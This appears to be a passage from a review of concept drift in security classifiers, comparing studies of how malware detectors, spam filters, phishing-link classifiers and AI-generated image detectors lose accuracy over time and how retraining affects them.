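Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024), in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions*, found a much faster decline at Avast, another antivirus company. They took about 10,000 malicious and 10,000 legitimate Windows files for each day from July to December 2019. They trained neural networks on four weeks of files at a time and set each network's threshold so it would wrongly flag about 0.1% of legitimate files.

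The networks trained in July and early August detected only 60% to 75% of the malware in October. Networks trained on files from September detected more than 95%, a difference of at least 20 percentage points. On EMBER's 2018 files, where Bošanský and colleagues allowed a 1% false-alarm rate, the gap between the oldest and newest networks was often as high as 15 points.

The old networks later recovered somewhat, and in one week at the end of November they detected more than 80%. Their weakness in October was therefore probably due in large part to the malware spreading at the time, as with Drebin's uneven scores.

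The contrast with Sophos's figures is smaller than it looks, because those figures measure confidence, not detection rate. A network can classify a file correctly with low confidence, so the share of confident decisions can fall while accuracy stays the same. A network can also be wrong with high confidence, and the January network missed 5.7% of the HWorld files even where its confidence was high. Harang and Ducau left the relation between confidence and accuracy to later work, so nobody can convert their 4 points a quarter into a loss of detection.

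The amount of training data also differed. Each Sophos network was trained on 3 million files. Avast's was trained on about 390,000, because Bošanský and colleagues took four weeks of files and set aside 30% for other purposes. A smaller sample contains fewer examples of rare families, and a network trained on it may detect later variants of those families less reliably.

Avast's threshold was also very strict, so a moderate fall in scores could push many malicious files below it. A looser threshold would probably have made the decline look smaller. Harang and Ducau's trends are averages over many networks and months, whereas the 60% to 75% comes from the oldest networks in a bad month.

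Avast's result is more relevant than Sophos's to a company that depends on detection at a low false alarm rate, though the two agree on one point. Bošanský and colleagues altered malware to evade the classifier and added these artificial samples to the training data. This made the networks more robust against such alterations but hardly improved detection of real malware from the following week. The extra training might have helped more if most of the drift had come from malware authors evading classifiers, although their changes may differ from the artificial ones.

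### Retraining on a schedule or when drift appears

A company can retrain at fixed intervals or wait for signs of drift. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, compared the two policies on five families of Android malware from 2008 to 2020. They sorted each family's files by date and divided them into batches of 50. Each classifier had to tell one family from another.

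The update trigger doesn't require labeled files. An algorithm sorts two consecutive batches into clusters of similar files and measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. It then repeats this for the next overlapping pair of batches. If this measure changes by more than 0.05 from one pair to the next, the program treats the change as drift and retrains the classifier.

Retraining after every batch took 423 training runs. Retraining only when the trigger fired took 256, or 39% fewer, and average accuracy fell by less than 1%. The reduction in runs ranged from 31% for Malap, a family of spyware, to 49% for Boxer, which secretly sends text messages.

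Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, repeated the comparison on the same five families with 461 batches and two more triggers. The first is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around most of the files in a batch and responds when the proportion of later files outside it changes. The second is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution. The results below are for a neural network, averaged over 20 pairings of families.

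| Retraining policy | Average accuracy | Retrainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all |
| After every batch | 96.7% | none |
| Clustering trigger | 94.8% | about 58% |
| One-class trigger | 94.9% | about 65% |
| Statistical trigger | 93.8% | about 69% |

The one-class trigger kept most of the benefit of constant retraining while retraining only about 35 times per 100 batches. It also took the least computing time of the three.

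Neither experiment closely matches real use. The classifiers distinguished malware families from one another and were given no legitimate apps, so the accuracy figures don't measure false alarms. In each retraining, the classifier was trained on the first part of a batch and tested on the rest of it. In real use, new malware would already be arriving while the classifier waited for labels.

Berruz Chungata and colleagues also chose each model's settings by its accuracy on the test files, because they had too few files to set some aside for this purpose. They acknowledge that this gives an upper bound on performance. The method most favours retraining after every batch, because each model is then used only on the batch that determined its settings. The gap between 82.5% and 96.7% may therefore exaggerate the benefit of retraining.

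The savings depend on the schedule that the triggers are compared with. Retraining after every 50 files is very frequent, and retraining after every third batch would also have saved about two thirds of the training runs. Neither experiment includes an evenly spaced schedule with the same number of retrainings as the trigger. They show that a classifier can skip many updates with little loss in performance, but not that retraining on a trigger works better than retraining equally often at regular intervals.

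## Spam rules and trained spam filters

Antivirus companies could publish a new signature within hours because each signature works independently. SpamAssassin's developers could not add rules that quickly. SpamAssassin adds up the scores of many rules, so a new rule can push legitimate messages over the threshold unless the developers adjust other scores too. According to an old page on the Apache SpamAssassin wiki, recalculating all the scores took about four weeks, and the latest round had used 1,690,967 messages. The page concludes that daily or weekly updates "aren't practical".

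A note on that page now calls it obsolete, because the project does publish updates. Its sa-update program downloads new rules and scores between releases. According to the Apache SpamAssassin guide to the program, a new release could take many months, whereas sa-update can deliver a rule within minutes. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* describes a script that builds an update every night and chooses rules based on the previous day's accuracy figures.

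Slow releases may have been enough in the early years. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin* (2004), an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found that the filter's effectiveness hardly changed over two years as both the filter and spam evolved. Measuring how a release ages without updates requires running an old release on newer spam.

### Six releases and twelve years of spam

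Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, ran six SpamAssassin releases from 2002 to 2009 on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The messages came from the Spam Archive, which collects mail sent to trap addresses. Nobody uses these addresses for real correspondence, so practically everything they receive is spam. Guerra and colleagues switched off the rules that consult blacklists because they could not always get the blacklists from past years.

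For each message, Guerra and colleagues identified the SpamAssassin release with the most matching rules and called it the best. Release 3.2.0, which they date to January 2007, was the best for more than 65% of the spam from 2006 but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. Every other release except the oldest also did best on spam from the year before it came out. The researchers conclude that spammers start to drop their old tricks as soon as a new release detects them. This is plausible because SpamAssassin is free and its rules are public, so a spammer can run a message through the new release and change whatever matches.

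But the same pattern could appear even if no spammer had looked at SpamAssassin. Developers write rules for spam they have already collected, and they keep the rules that match it well. The rules in a release from January 2007 are therefore based on spam from 2006 and earlier. If spam then changes for any reason, such as a new product to advertise, the rules match it less well.

The archive itself may also have caused part of the drop. *Is Email Business Dying?* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2014) studied the same collection and reports its owner Bruce Guenter's explanation for a spike in volume in 2006. One trap had a wildcard address, which accepts mail for any name at a domain, and it received more and more spam, most of it duplicates. Guenter disabled it after 2006. If release 3.2.0 happened to match that mail well, its share would have fallen in 2007 without any change in what spammers sent.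 Guerra and colleagues noticed that the spam of 2006 was peculiar, because release 3.3.0, from 2009, was the best for several earlier years but not for that one.

### Old and new spam in the same year

A release can stop being the best match and still catch most spam. Guerra and colleagues also recorded whether each release would flag each message at the default threshold of 5.0. An algorithm then sorted the messages into four groups by how the releases treated them. The table shows the share of each group that each release caught.

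| Kind of spam | Share of archive | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-known | 41% | 57% | 79% | 83% | 88% | 98% | 97% |
| Caught reliably since 2007 | 36% | 7% | 6% | 2% | 22% | 100% | 99% |
| Caught reliably only in 2009 | 12% | 18% | 20% | 1% | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Mostly missed | 11% | 17% | 15% | 2% | 2% | 33% | 0% |

In 2010, about 20% of spam was of the long-known kind and almost 50% was of the kind that SpamAssassin had caught reliably since 2007. If release 3.2.0 did as well on these two kinds in 2010 as in the archive as a whole, it still caught roughly 70% of all spam three years after it came out. In that case, its detection rate fell by at most about 30 points in three years, while its share of best matches fell by more than 35 points in one. Much of the spam it missed was of the kind that only the 2009 release caught. That kind made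 up less than 10% of spam each year until 2007 and then grew.

These rates don't measure false alarms, because the archive contains no legitimate mail. The newer releases may have done better partly because they flagged more messages of every kind.

Spammers changed their methods at different times. Release 3.3.0 was the best match for 60% of the spam from 2010, but release 3.2.0 was the best match for more than 15%, and even older releases for some of the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers relied on old bulk-mail software or still believed their old tricks worked. Formal models of how filters and spammers compete often assume a single spammer, which does not fit these results.

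The mixture makes it risky to replace old rules with new ones. Release 3.3.0 added 92 rules, dropped 253, and caught practically none of the kind of spam that was mostly missed, although the previous release had caught a third of it. That kind was most common before 2002, so dropping the rules did little harm at first, but its share had begun to rise slightly again by 2010. Guerra and colleagues propose running old and new filters together.

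Other studies found that much of spam stays the same or comes back. Guerra and colleagues cite Sullivan's (2004) analysis of 2,500 spam messages, which summarized the pattern of matching SpamAssassin rules in two combined measures. The measure that stayed stable over time held 70% of the information, and the one that changed held 16%. Sullivan called the volatility of spam a myth. In the Spam Archive, Wang and colleagues found that business news was the leading topic until 2004, gave way to software for about a year and then returned. Fawcett observed a burst of the word "christmas" late in 2002 and expected it to recur every year. A filter that discards everything it learned from last December's spam would have to relearn some of it.

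### Tricks that vanished and tricks that spread

Guerra and colleagues also compared how common individual tricks were before and after SpamAssassin began to detect them. The table shows some of the largest changes. Its descriptions of the tricks are based on the names of the rules.

| Trick | First release with the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message identifier that imitates Microsoft Outlook's incorrectly | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
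| Message identifier with telltale zeroes | 2003 | 15% | 0% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Forbidden characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name looks like a home connection | 2004 | 1% | 7% |
| Sending computer gives a numerical address as its name | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Pu and Webb had already named these two outcomes in a 2006 study of spam. They called it extinction when a trick declined to zero or nearly zero, and coexistence when spammers kept using it although filters detected it. Irwin and Friedman, who repeated the study in *Spam Construction Trends*, report that Pu and Webb classed 236 of 495 SpamAssassin tests (48%) as extinct, 64 (13%) as coexisting and 195 (39%) as too variable or mixed for either group.

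Irwin and Friedman classed 51% of the tests as extinct and 31% as coexisting in their own collection of 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007. Their results are hard to compare with Pu and Webb's, because Pu and Webb did not publish their exact criteria and Irwin and Friedman had to devise their own. Under the new criteria, a test could count as extinct even if it had hardly ever matched a message, so 51% probably overstates the share of spam tricks that died out.

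A spam trick can die out after a new rule without the rule being the cause. Developers have most reason to write a rule when a trick is common, and many tricks would become rarer after their peak anyway. Timing can help separate the two causes, as with HTML tricks such as comments in the middle of words, which declined slowly from the end of 2003. Pu and Webb credited filters with the decline. Guerra and colleagues agree, because SpamAssassin's rules against these tricks first appeared in release 3.0.0, but that release came out in 2004, after the decline had begun. Other filters may have started it, since Fawcett wrote in 2003 that some already removed bogus HTML and treated it as evidence of spam.

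Mason's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* is a better test of timing. It follows one rule through mail from January 2004 to May 2005. The rule matches a particular format of the line that separates the parts of a message. It matched 17.5% of the project's spam and no legitimate mail. A contributor proposed it on 15 May 2004, and anyone could read it in the project's public code from the next day. It reached ordinary users with release 3.0.0 in mid-September.

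The rule stayed about equally effective for the four months when it was public but unreleased. Its effectiveness then declined slowly, and in May 2005 it still matched a good portion of spam. If spam had only been drifting away from the mail the contributor wrote the rule for, the rule would probably have become somewhat less effective in the first four months too. The delay therefore suggests that some spammers reacted to the release, though slowly.

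Mason guesses that spammers were slow to evade the rule because many used pirated mailing software and so received no updates, or because they cared less about evading SpamAssassin than about evading the filters of AOL, then a large internet provider. However, Mason picked this rule to show that a successful rule can last a long time, so it is not typical.

How easily a spammer can change the feature that a rule detects may also matter. Five of the ten tricks that Guerra and colleagues list as spreading involve the greeting a computer sends when it connects to a mail server. Spammers of the time sent much of their mail through botnets, which are networks of other people's infected computers. Changing how thousands of these computers connect probably takes more work than rewriting a subject line in lower case, which takes seconds. The spread of these tricks may reflect the growth of botnets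 more than any failure of the rules, since a rule becomes more useful as the trick it detects spreads.

### Trained filters with old training mail

A trained spam filter still depends on past mail, even though no developer has to write its rules. In *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters* ("ham" is legitimate mail), Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) measured how much the age of that mail matters. They used mail from two people, called MrJ (about 207,000 messages from 330 days) and MrX (160,000 from about eight months). Their filter splits the first 3,500 characters of a message into overlapping sequences of four characters and learns a weight for each sequence.

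Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested every version of the filter on the most recent month of mail, and trained each on a single month, going further back each time. Because every version sorted the same messages, an unusually difficult test month could not be mistaken for decay, as may have happened with Avast's networks in October 2019.

They measured error as 1 − AUC, the share of pairs of one spam and one legitimate message that the filter ranks wrongly. For MrJ, the error rose from about 0.015% with the newest training mail to 0.025% with mail about ten months old, or from one or two pairs in 10,000 to two or three. The 95% confidence interval ran from about 0.005% to 0.05% throughout, so this small rise may be due to chance.

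The error for MrX rose much faster, from 0.02% to 0.2% when the training mail was about six months old, although it was only 0.1% when the mail was about seven months old. MrX received only about 1,000 legitimate messages a month, so a few unusual ones could have changed the result. An error of 0.2% still means an AUC of 0.998.

Martins da Cruz and Cormack also counted errors at a fixed threshold. When they trained the filter on the oldest spam and new legitimate mail, it wrongly flagged 60 legitimate messages in the MrJ mailbox, about 1.1% of the test month's legitimate mail. Of these, 26 were newsletters from the New York Times, CNN and other news organisations, which did not resemble the rest of the mailbox. Changes in legitimate mail can thus cause errors even if nobody is trying to evade the filter.

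The filter went out of date faster when it used only the body of each message. As the training mail got older, its error rose from 0.02% to 0.1% for MrJ and from 0.6% to 1.7% for MrX. Headers, which record how a message travelled, seem to have kept the full filter accurate for longer. Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest this is because spammers changed their wording often but kept sending through botnets, which may also explain the spreading tricks.

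They conclude that a filter does not always need recent training mail. This is a cautious claim about one learning method, two people and less than a year. Each filter was also trained on only one person's mail. A filter for millions of people has to handle far more varied legitimate mail, and spammers have more reason to evade it.

### New spam with old legitimate mail

New spam is often easier to get than new legitimate mail, because trap addresses collect it automatically without compromising anyone's privacy. A filter's operator might therefore retrain it on new spam but keep using the old legitimate mail. When Martins da Cruz and Cormack tried this on MrX, the filter missed almost no spam but misclassified far more legitimate mail, even when the legitimate training mail was only a month or two old.

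The filter had learned to tell new messages from old ones. In its training data, all the spam was recent and all the legitimate mail was older, so any sign of a recent date was a good predictor of spam. Every message in the test month was recent, so the filter flagged many legitimate ones. When it was trained on old spam and new legitimate mail instead, it let spam through.

To find out which signs the filter was using, Martins da Cruz and Cormack trained it to separate new messages from old ones instead of spam from legitimate mail. The strongest features included:

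- time-zone labels that change with daylight saving time
- names and software versions of mail servers
- message identifiers that programs derive from the clock
- phrases such as "thanks for making 2006 a great year"

Deleting only the explicit dates in the headers brought no measurable benefit. Deleting the headers altogether removed the effect but increased the overall error about tenfold. Deleting just the identified signs of age worked best. A filter trained entirely on new mail was then as accurate as before, and one trained on old spam and new legitimate mail was nearly as accurate.

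Even after this cleaning, replacing only one class of training mail in MrJ still raised the errors on the other class. Martins da Cruz and Cormack also tested adding new mail to the training data without removing the old. Adding new mail from both classes gave the lowest overall error. Adding it from only one class lowered the overall error compared with adding nothing, but also raised the errors on the other class.

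The makers of an image detector could make the same mistake by adding pictures from new generators to the training data without adding recent photographs. The detector could then learn to treat signs that a picture is recent as signs that it was made by AI.

### A test over eight years on phishing links

Neither mailbox covers a full year. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, tested a longer period, but on web addresses rather than whole messages. They trained classifiers to distinguish phishing addresses, which lead to sites that steal personal information, from legitimate ones. The classifiers used up to 75 features, such as the characters in the address and whether it redirects the visitor. The table gives detection rates for a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

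| Year of training data | Same year | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 56.2% | 65.9% | 56.9% |
| 2019 | 83.1% | – | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 2021 | 78.4% | – | – | 68.9% |

The 2016 classifier also raised more false alarms on later data, wrongly flagging 10.8% of legitimate addresses from 2016, 33.4% of those from 2021 and 19.3% of those from 2024.

Decay may not explain all of this decline, which looks much steeper than in the two mailboxes. The classifier lost 30 points by 2019 and then hardly any more by 2024, an odd pattern for decay. Fernando and Komninos took the data from several collections, whose makers may have chosen the addresses differently. The same-year figures are also probably too high, because they come from random splits.

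Another experiment by Fernando and Komninos supports this doubt. They trained on earlier addresses and tested on later ones within each of three further collections, which cover one to three years. The random forest still detected 93.9% to 96.5% of phishing addresses. These collections came with their own features, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that much of the 30-point loss came from changing the source of the data.

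### How mail providers update their filters

Large mail providers publish little about how often they retrain their spam filters. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* on anti-spam protection, as it stood in March 2026, describes how Microsoft 365, its online office service, handles new variants of spam. The filters have no information to detect a new variant until Microsoft's analysts capture and analyse a sample and update the filters. Customers can speed this up by submitting messages that got through. Microsoft does not state how long an update takes or how often it retrains its models.

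Google says in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* that machine learning and user feedback enable Gmail to adapt to new spam. Cloudflare, which sells email security, says it continuously refines a model for one type of unwanted sales message, using newly observed messages without waiting for many users to report misses. Neither company gives an update interval, so SpamAssassin's nightly build remains the clearest published schedule.

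Microsoft stops most spam by checking the internet address of the sending server, before it examines the text. A provider that blocks a known spam server does not need to recognise the latest wording of that server's messages. Guerra and colleagues had to leave address checks out of their experiment, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack tested only what a filter can read in the message itself.

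## Image detectors tested on generators released after their training

An image detector usually has only the picture to examine, whereas a mail provider can also block known spam servers. The detector's success on a new generator therefore depends on how much the new pictures resemble those in its training data. Researchers first measured this by training detectors on one generator and testing them on others. Later tests followed the order in which generators came out.

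### From one GAN to ten other generators

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, trained a detector using fake images from a single GAN, ProGAN, and tested it on ten other generators. The training set had 720,000 images, half of them real. They randomly blurred or JPEG-compressed many of the training images to imitate what happens to images in use.

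The detector's scores are average precision, which, like AUC, depends only on how the detector ranks the pictures. Chance is 50% and a perfect score is 100%. The detector scored above 95% on six of the ten generators, including 98.5% on StyleGAN, and it scored 88.2% on BigGAN. It did much worse on a program that enlarges small photographs (63.9%) and on face swaps (66.3%).

The blurring and compression partly determined which generators the detector recognised. Without them, it scored 93.6% on the enlarged photographs and 98.2% on the face swaps, but only 72.2% on BigGAN and 67.0% on GauGAN. Variety in the training pictures also helped. The average score rose from 81.3% for a detector trained on only two kinds of scene or object to 91.4% for one trained on 16 kinds.

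Two of the ten generators were older than ProGAN, so this was not a test in date order. But the detector also worked on StyleGAN2, which came out after Wang and colleagues had written the paper. All these generators used convolutional networks that enlarge an image in steps, so the good results show transfer within one broad family of designs. The "for now" in the paper's title was justified, because the detector, later called CNNSpot, came last in a 2026 comparison that included many diffusion models.

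### Fourteen generators in order of release

Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, were the first to train a detector on image generators in the order they were released. The Adobe researchers collected 570,221 pictures from 14 generators released between June 2020 and March 2023. They trained the detector on pictures from the oldest generator, then added the other generators one at a time, keeping all the earlier pictures. After each step they tested the detector on all 14 generators, including those it had not yet been trained on.

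Once a generator was in the training data, the detector separated its pictures from real ones perfectly (an AUC of 1.00) and caught at least 96% of them. Its performance on older generators stayed about the same when Epstein and colleagues added newer ones to the training data.

The most useful results come from testing the detector on each new generator just before it was added to the training data. The AUC was 0.98 or higher in at least ten of these 13 tests, including those on Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 and four versions of Midjourney. Detection rates were less consistent. On GLIDE, a text-to-image model from December 2021, the AUC was perfect, but the detector caught only 15% of the pictures because most of their scores were below its threshold.

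The detection rate was also fairly low on the last generator, Adobe's Firefly, even after training on the other 13. Epstein and colleagues think Firefly differs significantly from earlier models, but its design is secret. Detectors got better at recognising unseen generators as they were trained on more of the earlier ones, but did worse on generators released longer after those in their training data. The researchers concluded that detectors would still need training on new releases.

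Adding some generators' images to the training data helped the detector much more than adding others. Adding Latent Diffusion, the forerunner of Stable Diffusion, raised the AUC for Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, whose design is not public. Adding Midjourney version 3 raised the detection rate for versions 4 and 5.

### AI-GenBench

*AI-GenBench* (Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) standardizes this kind of test. It sorts 36 generators by release date into nine periods of four generators each.

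| Period | Release dates | Generators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mar–Nov 2017 | CycleGAN, Cascaded Refinement Networks, ProGAN, StarGAN |
| 2 | Jun–Dec 2018 | SN-PatchGAN, BigGAN, IMLE, StyleGAN |
| 3 | Mar 2019–Nov 2020 | GauGAN, StyleGAN2, DDPM, CIPS |
| 4 | Dec 2020–Jun 2021 | VQGAN, GANsformer, ADM, StyleGAN3 |
| 5 | Sep–Nov 2021 | LaMa, FaceSynthetics, ProjectedGAN, Palette |
| 6 | Nov–Dec 2021 | VQ-Diffusion, Denoising Diffusion GAN, GLIDE, Latent Diffusion |
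| 7 | Feb–Jun 2022 | Midjourney, MAT, two versions of Diffusion-GAN |
| 8 | Aug 2022–Apr 2023 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, DeepFloyd IF |
| 9 | Jul 2023–Aug 2024 | Stable Diffusion XL, DALL-E 3, two versions of FLUX.1 |

Each generator supplies 4,000 pictures for training and 1,000 for testing, and the benchmark has as many real pictures as generated ones. The procedure is:

1. Train the detector on period 1.
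2. Test it on other pictures from the same generators (the past) and on the generators of period 2 (the next period).
3. Add period 2 to the training data, continue training, and test on periods 1 and 2 and on period 3.
4. Repeat until the training data include all nine periods, which gives eight tests on a next period.

Before testing, the program compresses, blurs, resizes and crops the pictures and adds noise, to imitate what happens to them on social media.

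Pellegrini and colleagues built detectors on three general-purpose vision models, either retraining the whole model or training only a final layer on top of it. The table shows the averages over the eight next-period tests.

| Vision model | AUC, whole model retrained | Accuracy | AUC, final layer only | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 (small) | 0.818 | 73.4% | 0.777 | 69.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (large) | 0.920 | 85.3% | 0.885 | 76.3% |
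| DINOv2, ViT-L/14 (large) | 0.942 | 84.1% | 0.885 | 79.3% |

Even the best detectors misclassified about 15% of pictures when the generators were one period newer than the detectors' training data. Pellegrini and colleagues describe known generators as relatively easy to identify. When they combined the past and the next period in one test, results improved more steadily from step to step, because known generators made up a growing share of the test.

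Performance dropped in two periods, which the averages don't show. The larger drop came in period 8, when the detectors were first tested on Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF, and the smaller in period 6, with GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and other early diffusion models. Pellegrini and colleagues attribute both drops to changes in technology.

The drop at Stable Diffusion is surprising, because Epstein and colleagues' detector had an AUC of at least 0.98 on the first version of Stable Diffusion before being trained on its pictures. Both detectors had already been trained on Latent Diffusion. One likely reason for the difference is that Epstein and colleagues only cropped their test pictures. The training data also differed, since Midjourney supplied about half of the generated pictures that Epstein and colleagues had used by that point, whereas most of the 28 generators in AI-GenBench's training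 data were GANs or other older designs. A detector may need more than a few thousand pictures of a new type when they are mixed with many older ones.

### Released detectors on recent commercial generators

Most users run a detector as its makers released it. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 pretrained variants of 16 detectors this way in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, with the threshold fixed at 0.5. They drew the test images from 12 collections, which together hold 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The table shows average accuracy for some of the generators.

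| Generator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ProGAN | 87% |
| StyleGAN2 | 82% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 73% |
| DALL-E 3 | 31% |
| Midjourney v7 | 24% |
| FLUX Dev | 21% |
| Imagen 4 | 19% |
| Firefly v4 | 18% |

These figures are probably detection rates, because an accuracy of 18% on an equal mixture of real and generated pictures would be far below chance. The average fell from about 79% for generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% for those released in 2024. The decline was uneven, and a few detectors were still almost perfect on many recent generators. But the best detector overall, Community Forensics, caught only 35% to 42% of pictures from the newest commercial generators.

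Many of the detectors had been trained on images from ProGAN or Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the high figures for those generators partly reflect familiarity. Ren and colleagues make a similar point about the two easiest collections, where average accuracy was about 80%. The fall from 79% to 38% therefore combines the effect of moving from familiar to unfamiliar generators with any further decline over time.

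Ren and colleagues tested versions of the detector AIDE that had the same design but different training data. On a collection that included images from dozens of recent generators, the version trained on GenImage, which includes images from diffusion models, scored 53.5%, and the version trained only on ProGAN scored 4.7%.

The paper's exact figures may be unreliable. It gives the best detector's mean accuracy as both 75.0% and 78.0%. In its full table of results, 14 detectors each have the same accuracy, to within 0.1 percentage points, on two unrelated collections, which suggests an error in the data. Such errors are less likely to explain the large gap in accuracy between old and recent generators, but that gap comes from one flawed study.

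### Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the shifted threshold

Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) report both the detection rate and the AUC in *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, so readers can estimate how much of a detector's drop in performance on a new generator comes from its threshold.

Thakur and colleagues trained five new detectors on older material: artwork from Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1, and human paintings in ten styles. Each detector was an unchanged vision model with a linear classifier on top. They chose each detector's threshold on a separate set of pictures from the same generators and did not change it afterward.

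The test used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which replaces the convolutional network of its predecessors with a transformer, a different type of neural network. A captioning program described 10,000 human artworks, and the generator made one picture from each description. The generated pictures therefore had similar subjects and styles to the human artworks, so differences in content are unlikely to explain the results.

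Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of the detection rate and the share of human artworks that the detector correctly accepts. The last column is an estimate of the highest balanced accuracy that a new threshold could give. It assumes that the scores of human and generated pictures both follow bell curves of equal width, in which case

best balanced accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the familiar generators, this formula reproduces the detectors' actual results to within half a percentage point.

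| Vision model | Detection rate, familiar generators | Detection rate, SD 3.5 | AUC, SD 3.5 | Balanced accuracy, SD 3.5 | Estimate with best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.7% | 56.8% | 0.966 | 78.3% | 90% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 97.3% | 55.6% | 0.926 | 76.4% | 85% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 94.8% | 47.5% | 0.880 | 71.6% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.2% | 46.2% | 0.878 | 71.3% | 79% |
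| ResNet-18 | 92.9% | 41.9% | 0.796 | 66.9% | 72% |

Detection rates fell by 42 to 51 percentage points across all five detectors. False alarm rates hardly changed, so the detectors gave generated pictures lower scores but scored human artworks about the same as before.

The CLIP detector's balanced accuracy was 21 points lower than on familiar generators, and a new threshold could recover about 12 of those points. ResNet-18, the weakest detector, could recover only about 5 of the 26 points it lost. The threshold therefore accounts for between a fifth and just over half of the loss, with a larger share in the better detectors.

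Recovering those points by moving to the best threshold would also make the CLIP detector wrongly flag roughly one human artwork in ten, compared with one in 500 at the old threshold. If that many false accusations are unacceptable in an art market, the detector would need a stricter threshold and would miss more generated pictures.

The losses also depended on the style of the artwork. On average, the detectors caught 75.8% of the generated pictures in the style of Japanese woodblock prints, but only 33.7% of those in a Realist style. Thakur and colleagues suggest that the prints' flat colours and bold outlines remain distinctive in the new generator's output.

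### Detectors that hardly declined

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, which presents FOX, a detector based on the large vision model DINOv3. FOX's average AUC was 0.961 across 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024. An older method, SPAI, did no worse on the newest 14 (0.825) than on all 33 (0.822).

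The group of 33 includes the newest 14, which makes the difference look smaller, so the table compares the 14 with the other 19. The averages are calculated from the paper's results for each generator. "Retrained" means the researchers trained the detector on the same pictures as FOX.

| Detector | 19 older generators | 14 newest | Newest without FLUX.2 Klein |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOX | 0.981 | 0.934 | 0.965 |
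| DINO-MAC, retrained | 0.959 | 0.856 | 0.890 |
| B-Free, retrained | 0.937 | 0.888 | 0.921 |
| RINE, retrained | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.871 |
| SPAI, retrained | 0.819 | 0.825 | 0.846 |
| B-Free, as released | 0.965 | 0.863 | 0.895 |
| SPAI, as released | 0.862 | 0.691 | 0.718 |
| SIDA, as released | 0.877 | 0.917 | 0.928 |

A single generator, FLUX.2 Klein, accounts for about two thirds of FOX's decline. FOX's AUC on it was 0.536, hardly better than chance. Excluding FLUX.2 Klein, RINE and SPAI show no decline after retraining, and B-Free and FOX lose less than two points.

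However, at least one of the 14 "newest" generators, Lumina-Image 2.0, came out before the detectors were trained. December 2024 is the release date of Chameleon, the collection the researchers used to choose the best version of each detector during training. The training pictures are newer. Of the 360,000 generated ones, 98.4% came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the rest came from an editing program called ICEdit and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. GPT-Image-1 came out in 2025, after Lumina-Image 2.0.

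The training data therefore included images from relatives of some test generators, but none from the exact versions tested. Nano Banana Pro is another Google model, and GPT-Image-1.5 and GPT-Image-2 are successors of GPT-Image-1. This overlap does not seem to explain FOX's high average, which is 0.932 without these three generators. FOX did better on Wan 2.5 (0.999) and Seedream 5.0 (0.993), which have no obvious relative in the training data, than on GPT-Image-2 (0.907). Training on recent images may help detectors with other generators from the same years, whichever company makes them.

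The released version of SPAI had an AUC of 0.862 on the older generators and 0.691 on the newest. Retraining raised the AUC on the newest generators to 0.825 but lowered it on the older ones to 0.819, a side effect known as forgetting. On Stable Diffusion 1.3, the AUC fell from 0.990 to 0.806. The retrained version's average was therefore stable across old and new generators because it had improved on new images and worsened on old ones. This stability is evidence that recent training data helps, but it does not show that an old copy of SPAI would have kept its accuracy.

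FOX also shows both kinds of failure at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Its accuracy on Firefly was 58.7%, but by the formula above, its AUC of 0.900 would allow about 82% with the best threshold. Its accuracy on FLUX.2 Klein was 53.8%, and because its AUC there was near chance, changing the threshold would not help much.

### New designs and the passage of time

The dates in AI-GenBench help separate the effect of new designs from that of the passage of time. Performance dropped on the generators in period 6, which appeared in November and December 2021, even though the newest generators in the training data were also from that November. The generators in period 3 were up to 23 months newer than anything in the training data, and those in period 9 up to 16 months newer, but Pellegrini and colleagues report no noticeable drop for either. The comparison is rough, because the detectors had been trained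 on only eight generators before the test on period 3, so their results may already have been mediocre, with less room to fall.

Detectors' results on individual generators also track release dates poorly. FOX had its second-lowest AUC on Firefly, released in 2023, and scored higher on 13 of the 14 newest generators. SIDA, another detector in the same comparison, did better on the newest generators than on the older ones. Its AUC was 0.955 on Midjourney v7 but 0.611 on DALL-E 2, presumably because its training images came from fairly recent generators.

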